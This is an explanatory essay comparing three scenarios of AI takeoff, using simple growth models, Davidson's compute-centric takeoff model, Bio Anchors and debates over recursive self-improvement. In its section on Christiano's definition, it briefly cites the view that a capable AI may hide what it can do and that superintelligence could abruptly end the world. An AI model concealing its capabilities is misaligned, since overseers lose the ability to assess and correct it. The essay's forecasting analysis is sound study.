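# Three scenarios of AI takeoff: no feedback, gradual feedback and a single insight

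## The three scenarios and how to tell their curves apart

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from helping with some human work to matching, and then exceeding, people at nearly all of it. Forecasters disagree about when it will begin, how long it will last, and whether AI will improve smoothly or in a single leap. They have often used "slow" and "fast" for all three disagreements, which has caused a lot of confusion.

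In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander drew three simple graphs of how AI progress might go. They appeared on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in a review of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Davidson asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. A task counts as readily automatable if organisations would find it profitable to automate and could do so within a year if they gave it priority. He estimates this time with an economic model in which AI helps with AI research, and Alexander drew the graphs to show what difference that help makes.

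In the no-feedback scenario, the graph of AI progress is a straight line. AI systems keep getting better, but better AI does not speed up the research that produces the next system, so the field moves at a constant rate. Alexander described this as a world with no takeoff, although AI can still reach and surpass human level.

In the gradual-feedback scenario, the line bends upward. Early tools such as Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, save researchers a little time. Somewhat better systems might predict good settings for a training run and save more time. Systems close to human level, working on their own, could do the vast majority of the research. So the early stages take slightly less time than a straight line would suggest, and the late stages take far less.

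In the single-insight scenario, the curve rises modestly until somebody finds the one idea that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence", then jumps straight from far below human level to human level or beyond. People who take this scenario seriously often point to the step from chimpanzees to humans.

### A small model

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so four orders of magnitude are a factor of 10,000. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system, and effective compute adjusts that number upward for better algorithms. In Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software quality, so one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress goes with AI's help than without it. At a speed-up of 2, researchers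 make a year's progress in six months.

Let x be the effective compute of the most advanced AI, in orders of magnitude above its level at the start of takeoff, and let g be the rate at which x grows without AI's help. Then:

- No feedback: dx/dt = g
- Gradual feedback: dx/dt = g·m(x), where m rises with x
- Single insight: dx/dt = g until a random date, then a jump

The function m(x) is the research speed-up, and its shape strongly affects how long a gradual-feedback takeoff lasts. Because x counts factors of ten in effective compute, the straight line in the no-feedback scenario still means exponential growth.

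Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI is 4 orders of magnitude away and that g is 1 a year. Four is Davidson's best guess for his own gap, within a plausible range of about one to eight. The other numbers are invented. With no feedback, AI takes 4 years to cross the gap.

We can model gradual feedback with m = 2^x, so that the speed-up doubles with every order of magnitude, from 1 at the start to 16 at the end. The time needed to get from x = a to x = b is the integral of 1/2^x between those values, or (2^−a − 2^−b)/ln 2 years. The four orders of magnitude take 0.72, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.09 years (33 days), for a total of about 1.35 years. The formula implies infinite effective compute after 1.44 years, so m has to level off at some point before then.

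The single-insight scenario needs the extra assumption that existing methods would leave AI well short of human level however much compute accumulates, and that only a discovery can close the gap. If steady growth in effective compute were enough, AI would cross the gap in 4 years without an insight. If the discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year, the chance that nobody has made it after t years is 0.9^t, which falls to one half at about 6.6 years. This is the median wait, and once the discovery is made, the transition takes no time. Because the yearly chance is constant, the median remaining wait is still 6.6 years after five years with no discovery, so observers can't use the time already passed to predict when the discovery will come.

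The table follows x through the first 16 months of the illustration.

| Time since the start | No feedback | Gradual feedback | Single insight, before the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 12 months | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 15 months | 1.25 | 2.90 | 1.25 |
| 16 months | 1.33 | 3.72 | 1.33 |

At three months, the difference between feedback and no feedback is 0.02 orders of magnitude, which would be very hard to detect in practice. Halfway through its 16 months, the gradual-feedback curve has covered less than a quarter of the gap, so most of the evidence that would identify it arrives in the second half.

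The no-feedback and single-insight columns are identical, and more trend data will not distinguish the two scenarios before the discovery. To choose between them, one has to judge whether existing methods can reach human level.

Even a clear upward bend would not prove feedback, because g can rise too. If companies double their spending on training, x climbs faster with no help from AI. Finding m requires comparing actual progress with the progress the same people and chips would have made without AI, which nobody observes directly.

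The model also helps clarify the term "intelligence explosion", which writers define differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, in contrast to the "rapid but largely steady" progress of recent years. The gradual-feedback illustration roughly fits this description by its last stretch, when a year's worth of progress takes about a month. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the term as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, which leads to exponential growth in capabilities. Capability measured by effective compute also grows exponentially in the no-feedback scenario, so the important words in this definition are "faster and better".

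Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a feedback loop sustains itself only if AI progress accelerates even with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. The equation for gradual feedback does not guarantee this. Its growth rate g may depend on adding more and more chips and staff, in which case AI multiplies a growth rate that people are still funding. A gradual-feedback takeoff could therefore be steep and still falter once funding stopped growing.

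### Why "slow" and "fast" mislead

Takeoff from gradual feedback is conventionally called "slow", and takeoff from a single insight is called "fast". If both curves reach human-level AI on the same day, the fast curve stays on its low trend until that day and then goes straight up, while the slow curve climbs to the same level gradually. The slow curve is therefore higher at every earlier date, which means AI becomes powerful sooner in the slow takeoff.

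Alexander noticed this about his own graphs and wondered in a footnote whether it was an artefact of where he had put the cliff. He thought it wasn't, because if a leap lies ahead, researchers with AI help will reach it sooner than they would alone. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the same dispute, makes the same point with Nick Bostrom's diagram of takeoff. If the difficulty of AI research stays constant, any acceleration before human level shortens the whole timeline.

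The LessWrong writer Raemon (2024) argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that policymakers who hear "slow takeoff" will think AI is a long way off, and proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". One reader replied that the usual terms seemed natural to them because "fast" had always suggested the slope of the curve. Both readings are reasonable English, which is the main reason the terms are confusing.

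The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a 2018 essay that slow takeoff seems to mean a larger impact from AI, sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls that phrasing disingenuous. He says people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, counting from the present. In his view, the two sides can't share a fixed date for when superintelligence comes within reach, because that date depends on what one believes about how cognition scales. On the graph he considers correct, the "slow" line starts to rise shortly before the "fast" one peaks, climbs gently and reaches the top later.

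Either graph can be right, because they make different comparisons. Christiano's holds the arrival date fixed and shows the world just before it, while Yudkowsky's starts from today and gives each side its own arrival date. The shapes of the curves do not determine which scenario arrives sooner. In the illustration above, gradual feedback arrives after 1.35 years and the insight after a median of 6.6, but the insight would probably come first if its chance were above roughly 40% a year instead of 10%.

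### Christiano's definition

Christiano's definition of slow takeoff uses world output, which people already measure, instead of AI capability. A takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts, because a four-year window that contains a one-year doubling will normally show a doubling too. As Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, though he put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

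Yudkowsky was willing to take the other side. He expects growth to stay near 5% a year until superintelligent AI abruptly ends the world. Some of his reasons concern AI itself, but others concern its surroundings. Regulators may keep self-driving cars off the road long after the cars can drive, and a sufficiently capable AI may hide what it can do. In either case, AI could improve smoothly without the improvement showing up in economic output.

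*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises a related difficulty, which can arise without regulators or deception. It divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI's part starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stays at 100. Total output at the start of successive years is then 100.1, 101, 110, 200 and 1,100. The first one-year doubling begins when total output is only about an eighth above its starting level, so no four-year doubling can have come before it. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI's contribution followed a single exponential throughout.

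So the definition mixes how quickly AI improves with how quickly the economy adopts it. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate points of disagreement among experts, which seems right. *Not all short timelines are created equal* suggests that many people who worry little about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but a transformed world much later, which is yet another sense of "slow takeoff".

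Forecasters also use different endpoints for takeoff. An older usage, which Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* follows, measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas Davidson measures from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess is about three years for his own interval and less than a year for the older one, so two forecasters who expect the same AI progress can give different takeoff times.

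### Fast but continuous

A discontinuity is a jump much larger than the earlier trend would have produced in the same time, so fast growth alone does not qualify. The gradual-feedback curve in the illustration grows more than a hundredfold in about its last four months, but it follows the same equation throughout. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives world output over the last 10,000 years as a historical parallel. Output roughly fits a single accelerating curve, yet the industrial revolution still looks sudden on a scale of millennia.

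A short takeoff doesn't require feedback either. Suppose that AI with large economic effects is 10 orders of magnitude away, that human-level AI is half an order beyond it, and that g stays at 1 order of magnitude a year. Progress then follows a straight line, but people wait ten years for AI with large economic effects and only six more months for human-level AI.

The same essay distinguishes a break in the level of AI capability from a break in its rate of growth. A single insight breaks the level. The rate alone breaks if AI only becomes useful for research above some threshold, so that m stays at 1 for the first three orders of magnitude and then leaps to 16. The crossing then takes three years and 23 days. Effective compute never jumps, but its growth rate does, and no one could foresee this from the first three years of data. Bostrom's diagram has two such breaks, one around human level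 and another where AI takes over most of the work of improving itself. This path combines the feedback of Alexander's gradual-feedback scenario with the lack of warning of his single-insight scenario, and none of his three graphs shows it.

The effects may be sudden even where both the level and the rate are smooth. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about improvement on a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but only someone who already knew which quantity to plot would see that.

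## No feedback: the case for a constant rate of progress

A constant rate of progress has to be constant in some unit. For effective compute, the unit is the order of magnitude, so a straight line means effective compute is growing exponentially. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, the unit is the point. On both scales, companies have so far needed exponentially growing inputs to make equal steps. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of training a frontier language model has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Five years of that growth would raise the cost of a training run from $1 billion to about $500 billion.

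People who expect progress to continue at a constant rate can accept that AI helps researchers. They can argue that AI research gets harder as it advances, so researchers need that help just to maintain the same pace.

### How harder ideas can absorb AI's help

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 study by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Chad Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They looked at computer chips, seed yields, medical innovation and the economy as a whole. Not Boring's *What Do You Do With an Idea?* (2024) recounts that in every case, it took more and more researchers to find the same number of ideas.

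A small model shows how this could keep AI progress on a straight line even while AI helps. Let S be the quality of AI software, and let H be the research effort that companies pay for, in staff and chips. Suppose that each doubling of S halves the percentage improvement that a given effort buys. Suppose also that AI multiplies the effort by S^a, where a measures the strength of the feedback. Then:

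growth rate of S = k · H · S^a / S

Here k is a constant. If H grows at a constant rate n and a is below 1, the growth rate of S settles at n/(1 − a). The table shows how fast software improves if companies double their research effort every year.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Doublings of software quality per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 |

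Each row is a straight line on a logarithmic graph. With a at 0.2, AI makes progress 25% faster than it would be otherwise, but the rate stays constant.

In the model, AI's help and the rising difficulty come into balance on their own. If software improves faster than n/(1 − a), ideas get harder to find more quickly than effort grows, and progress slows down. If it improves more slowly, effort grows faster than difficulty, and progress speeds up. The balance breaks only if a rises. At a = 1, AI's help fully offsets the growing difficulty, and progress accelerates for as long as companies add any effort of their own.

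Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the feedback from AI systems that do AI research against the diminishing returns that set in once researchers have made the easier improvements. Researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously and those who expect a constant rate of progress both accept that these two forces exist, but they disagree about how strong each one is.

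One reason to expect weak feedback is that AI speeds up only some of the work. If AI did half of all research tasks instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a 2019 model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if the automation is complete. If some parts still need people, and those parts matter enough, growth stays steady. Even a large speed-up in programming can therefore have a small effect on overall progress. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering by a factor of 1.6 but overall AI progress by only 1.15 or 1.2, because engineering is one part of the labour and labour is one of several inputs.

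There are also precedents for feedback without runaway progress. Chip designers rely on demanding software that runs faster on better chips, yet chips never began to improve uncontrollably, as *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out. Evolution has a similar loop, since a fitter species has a larger population and so more chances of a useful mutation. *Lossy self-improvement* expects friction to prevent runaway progress in AI research too, with more loss and repetition as companies add more agents and compute. It draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

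These cases fit the model with a small value of *a*. They are weaker evidence about the future, because people still did most of the work of designing chips, and none of them shows what happens when the technology can do all of the research.

A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy starts from chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns, and raises the possibility that designing better machines is similar. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time T it has grown roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. This argument depends heavily on how one measures intelligence. If intelligence meant effective compute, which has lately grown about tenfold a year, the same equation would describe a drastic slowdown. The post concludes only that people who predict an explosion have the burden of proof.

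The evidence that ideas get harder to find is also disputed. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt argues that much of the fall in American research productivity since 1960 reflects who became a researcher. As the profession expanded, it took in people with less aptitude for research, which lowered average ability by between 37% and 53%. Correcting for this shrinks the fall in productivity by the same proportion. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, but more slowly than raw counts of researchers suggest. A company that runs more copies of its best AI system doesn't lower the average ability of its workforce, so AI labour might avoid part of the decline that economists measured in people.

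### Bio Anchors

A forecaster can also build in a constant rate simply by leaving out AI's help. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020 in her Biological Anchors report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, which became the landmark forecast of its time. Her method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra took several guesses from biology. Some started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. Her weighted combination had a median of about 10^35 operations.
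2. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford in each future year, from trends in spending and in the price of chips. Better algorithms make each operation count for more, so they go in here too.
3. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the required amount.

In 2020 the most advanced AI was OpenAI's GPT-3, which took about 10^23 operations to train, so the gap was 12 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's calculation, the gap closes in the 2050s. The calculation includes no contribution to research from AI systems, even in the last years before the gap closes. When Davidson added this contribution in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

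By early 2026 the original date looked about twenty years too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) looks for the mistake using John Crox's comparison of Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The last two rows of the table follow from the growth rates by simple arithmetic.

| | Assumed | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.3x | 3.0x |
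| Growth in effective compute per year | 3.6x | 10.7x |
| Time per order of magnitude | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Time to cross 12 orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of chips. Their largest error was on algorithmic progress, which ran at 200% a year instead of the 30% they had assumed. They also made a smaller error by leaving out the lengthening of training runs.

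Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, and the required computation had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7x a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has trained yet. Later work found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. It is fast on hard tasks and slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by then.

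I think this history helps the no-feedback view more than it hurts it. Cotra's constant was too low, but AI progress was smooth and measurable, and Alexander judges that self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect. Growth of 10.7x a year covers 12 orders of magnitude by about 2032 without any acceleration, so a forecaster can reject feedback and still expect human-level AI soon. Crox's recalculation gives 2030, but it uses Davidson's model, which includes feedback.

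The division in the table is cruder than Cotra's model. With her growth rate it gives 2042, and her own median was later partly because she expected spending growth to slow eventually. But it does show that the date is more sensitive to the growth rate than to the required compute. At the faster rate, an error of three orders of magnitude in the required compute moves the date by three years, whereas the error in the growth rate moved it by ten. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that such a complicated model could depend so heavily on one or two parameters, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it treated its core variables as single fixed values. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

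Epoch AI's data can't rule out that AI contributed to the faster pace. The 3.0x figure measures what researchers achieved with the tools they had, and from 2020 to 2025 those tools increasingly included AI.

### Naam's estimate of the loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects progress that is extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he doubts that the process can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to do that, let alone to produce runaway growth.

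His case has four parts, which he restates in a second essay from October. First, he argues that real AI research is harder than benchmark scores suggest, since OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding results had led people to expect. Second, much more AI activity has produced only a little more useful work. Naam reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small chunks of text that language models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Third, keeping up the pace takes ever more resources, and Anthropic has said that more powerful AI was key to maintaining its current rate of progress. Finally, he estimates the strength of the whole feedback loop and finds it too weak.

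If experiments rise as a power of tokens, OpenAI's figures, a 124-fold increase in tokens and a 1.6-fold increase in experiments, imply an exponent of about 0.1. By Naam's arithmetic, a process with that exponent needs 1,024 times the input to double the output. But I wouldn't rely heavily on this number. The supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, however good its AI is, and researchers may use the extra tokens to choose better experiments, which a count of experiments wouldn't show.

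Naam estimates the strength of the loop with a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Wu (2026) wrote with other economists. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and took part because they want to know whether to expect AI progress to accelerate, according to METR (2026). The model traces loops of cause and effect and multiplies the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

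Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in research output improves AI by 0.4%. An initial improvement of 1% then leads to a further 0.2% (0.5 × 0.4), then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. If the product of the two numbers were 1 or more, the further improvements would never shrink.

If Naam's "strength" is this product, a loop that is five to ten times too weak has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In the small model above, that makes progress 11% to 25% faster than with no feedback, and the line stays straight. This is the best quantitative support I know of for something close to the no-feedback scenario.

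The case for a constant rate has two problems. Naam's estimate and Wu's are not independent, because they share a model, and Wu describes its calibration as back-of-the-envelope. More importantly, Wu finds that the loops appear to be strengthening. The rate of progress stays constant only if the loop's strength does, and progress speeds up well before the loop becomes self-sustaining. For example, raising the strength from 0.2 to 0.5 raises software progress from 1.25 doublings a year to 2. If the strength doubled every year, which is an arbitrary assumption, Naam's loop would become self-sustaining in between two and slightly more than three years. His estimate is therefore evidence about 2026, and a forecast for 2030 needs a separate argument that the loop will stay weak.

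Naam makes part of this case in the October essay, where he says that even AI that does all the research won't necessarily cause an explosion. Running many agents in parallel solves more problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, the gains shrink quickly on harder problems. He expects a self-sustaining loop to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and he sees little sign that more agents produce them. He also says the data are limited and he could be wrong, as forecasters who underestimated AI have been before.

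Wu also suggests that AI systems might improve on benchmarks of AI research without getting better at the broader tasks that matter economically. Progress on those benchmarks could then accelerate while the rest of AI progress continued at its previous rate.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that two other economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, reached similar conclusions by looking at costs. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more, and they conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The acceleration makes a strict no-feedback view harder to defend, because that view is right only if the extra spending caused all of it.

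### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, distinguished weak from strong recursion in November 2026, and people sometimes use this distinction to defend the scenario. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making better versions of itself. Metalsmiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers use software to write software. Ball considers weak recursion the historical norm. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. As far as we know, this has never happened.

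Ball accepts that AI companies now show weak recursion on a large and growing scale. He wrote his essay in response to METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Ball suspects that human researchers often specify those tasks, following goals that managers have set, and he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in what the companies have published.

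This distinction is useful, but it concerns who directs the research, not how the rate of progress changes. Ball himself says that weak recursion could make AI capabilities rise faster over the next year or so than they ever have. In Alexander's terms, that is gradual feedback. Even if people still run AI research, that is no reason to expect a constant rate of progress.

Ball uses the distinction to argue against banning the use of AI to improve AI. He says his views are his own, but he works at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in that question.

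Ball's argument about computing power does support the no-feedback side. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. Ball replies that companies have also enormously increased the compute they use to run AI systems for programming, designing experiments and producing training data, so their capital still limits the process.

### What would count against a constant rate

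The no-feedback view is wrong if research speeds up by more than growing inputs can explain. Testing this means counting researchers and the chips used to train models, run experiments and run AI assistants, then checking whether progress has sped up more than we would expect from their combined growth, given that new ideas also get harder to find.

The chips that run AI assistants are hard to classify, because their contribution can be credited to either spending or AI. Suppose a company buys ten times as many of them and its research goes twice as fast. The money could get the credit, since the company bought more inputs, or AI could, since the same chips would have achieved less without good AI to run on them. AI is the right answer when explaining the research speed-up, but the spending matters more when asking whether progress can continue without ever larger budgets.

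A steady trend doesn't prove that there is no feedback. If Anthropic is right that better AI has been key to keeping up its pace, its progress would have slowed without that help, and the graph would look the same as if AI had contributed nothing and ideas had stayed equally easy to find. One fast year doesn't refute the no-feedback view either. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a sceptical essay on METR's finding, lists other explanations, including a one-time jump and companies training towards the metrics. A rise in the rate of progress that continued for several years, across tasks that nobody had trained for, would be much harder to explain in these ways.

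Progress can also slow down. Epoch AI's 10.7x a year combines 3.6x more physical compute and 3.0x better algorithms, or 0.56 and 0.48 orders of magnitude. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the rate would fall by more than half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers need chips for their experiments. In the small model, if a = 0.2 and effort stops growing, the growth rate of software falls to a third of its initial value by the time software has improved fourfold.

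*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* argues that revenue has levelled off far below what would justify current spending, and that big cuts in AI development could follow. Falling prices would partly offset those cuts. Hindustan Times reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance drops about 13-fold a year, so a company with a flat budget could still run far more AI researchers of a given quality each year. Whether these AI researchers could make up for the missing growth in chips and staff depends on how strong the feedback has become by then.

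## Gradual feedback: how AI that helps with research speeds it up

Naam's estimate of a weak loop applies to AI systems that do a modest part of the research. The loop will get stronger if AI takes over more of the work, but how much stronger depends on how far the tasks left to people slow down the rest. Davidson built his 2023 model to quantify this. At each small time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the quality of AI software, the computation that a dollar buys, and the money spent on the run. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and those tasks determine how fast all three factors grow in the next step.

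Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces the website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the model.

### The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

Davidson assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. His median estimate is 10^36 operations, one order of magnitude above the Bio Anchors figure, because he requires the AI to do virtually every cognitive task. He estimates that training AI that could do 20% of these tasks would take 10^32 operations, so the gap between the two is four orders of magnitude.

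He thinks the gap is very uncertain and the evidence about it is weak. Most of that evidence appears in the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, where he compares AI systems with each other and with people and animals.

| Comparison | Reasoning | Implied gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Two more improvements of the same size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them | About 5 |
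| Language benchmarks | On current trends AI masters the easiest about 4 orders before the hardest, and real work is more varied | About 5 |
| The game of Go | Between 4 and 9 doublings of training compute separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player | 1 to 3 |
| Human brain size | A brain ten times larger might add over 100 IQ points, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute | About 2 |
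| Length of tasks | The hardest work may require training on tasks that last a month, while ten-second tasks are enough for the easiest | More than 5 |

The comparisons with Go players and brains probably make the gap look too small. They measure how quickly a system improves on a single scale of ability, but AI is very uneven across tasks. For example, a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. If AI does some jobs well long before it can do others, the gap from 20% to 100% is larger than the gap between a weak performer and a strong one at any single job.

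The difficulty of automating part of a job is a reason to expect a smaller gap between 20% and 100%. Suppose an AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan that somebody has to prepare in a special format. A company may not bother using the AI until it can also do the planning. If most jobs are like this, AI will reach 20% only shortly before it reaches 100%. Davidson's four orders of magnitude are a compromise between these considerations.

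A wider gap makes takeoff longer, but it can also make human-level AI arrive sooner. If training human-level AI takes 10^36 operations either way, but AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^30 operations instead of 10^32, then AI starts to help researchers when training runs are 100 times smaller. Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner rests on this trade-off. The model can be used to calculate the size of the trade-off.

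### Investment

When Davidson wrote the report, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI software and chip research. He expected this investment to grow much faster once investors and governments noticed what AI could do. He represents the change as a single moment, called "wake up", when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks.

After that moment, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. Worldwide spending on computation doubles about every three years. Research spending grows by about 17% a year for chips and 25% for software. Davidson based these rates on the growth of the semiconductor industry, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

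He also needs to know how much progress research money buys. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research doubles computation per dollar about five times. The same figure, the returns to research (r), is only 1.25 for software.

Davidson first works out how long takeoff would last if companies kept investing but never used AI for anything except demonstrations. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. At these rates, it takes about eight years to grow by four orders of magnitude. When he adds some bottlenecks that this rough calculation ignores, the time rises to 12 years.

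Then he lets AI help with research and with the rest of the economy, and takeoff shortens from 12 years to about five. Everything else in the model stays the same, so the difference is due to feedback, which makes takeoff about two and a half times as fast on average.

### The tasks AI can't do

Economists commonly model partial automation with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* builds its model around three CES functions: one for goods and services, one for chip research and one for software research. Outside AI, PIK's *REMIND*, a model of investment and development used in climate economics, combines its inputs in the same general way.

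Suppose that AI has automated a share s of research tasks. Let A be the effort that AI puts into each automated task, and H the effort that people put into each of the others. Then total research R is:

R = [s·A^ρ + (1 − s)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily more work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others:

- At ρ = 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes. R is just the weighted sum of A and H, so enough AI effort can replace people entirely.
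- As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes R = A^s · H^(1−s), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function.
- When ρ is negative, scarce inputs hold back the rest. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, R approaches whichever of A and H is smaller.

Davidson uses about −0.5, based on economic evidence that he considers only weakly relevant to AI research.

Suppose AI has automated 90% of tasks and people do the other 10%. Before automation, people put one unit of effort into each task. Now they can all work on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets 10 units. If AI also puts 10 units into each automated task, research goes ten times as fast as before, whatever the value of ρ. The table shows how the speedup changes as companies run more AI.

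| AI effort per automated task | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 91 | 79 | 68 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 631 | 277 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 5,012 | 606 | 32 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 1,000 | 32 |

With Davidson's value, the remaining 10% of tasks limit the speed-up to a factor of 1,000. Raising AI effort from 1,000 units to 10,000 only slightly more than doubles the pace of research. With ρ at −2, human work limits progress so much that nearly all the benefit comes from the first hundred units.

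In his review, Alexander loosely described ρ = 0 as the setting with no bottlenecks. AI effort can raise research without limit at ρ = 0, but research would stop if people abandoned their tenth of the tasks. Extra AI effort also brings diminishing gains. With half the tasks automated, companies would need four times as much AI effort to double the pace of research.

At ρ = −0.5, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − s)^3, which is 8 with half the tasks automated, 64 with three quarters, 1,000 with 90% and a million with 99%. The earlier example, in which instant automation of half the tasks only doubled the speed of research, is the extreme case where ρ is minus infinity. Davidson's range for half the tasks is two to eight.

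These maximums are not Davidson's forecast for research. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and chip researchers need laboratories and machines, so the full model includes a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. His "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI, with no extra equipment, would make chip research about 100 times faster and raise world output only about sixfold. A speed-up also fades if ideas get harder to find.

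Better software feeds back into research by making the next training run effectively larger, so AI can do more tasks, and by letting companies run more copies of AI on the tasks it can already do. *Takeoff speeds report* estimates when this starts to matter more than rising investment in people. In the simple Cobb-Douglas version of its model, AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the share of automated tasks multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year and the human contribution is 25%, AI contributes more than people once it has automated over a quarter of the tasks. Davidson guesses that bottlenecks would raise this threshold to about 35%.

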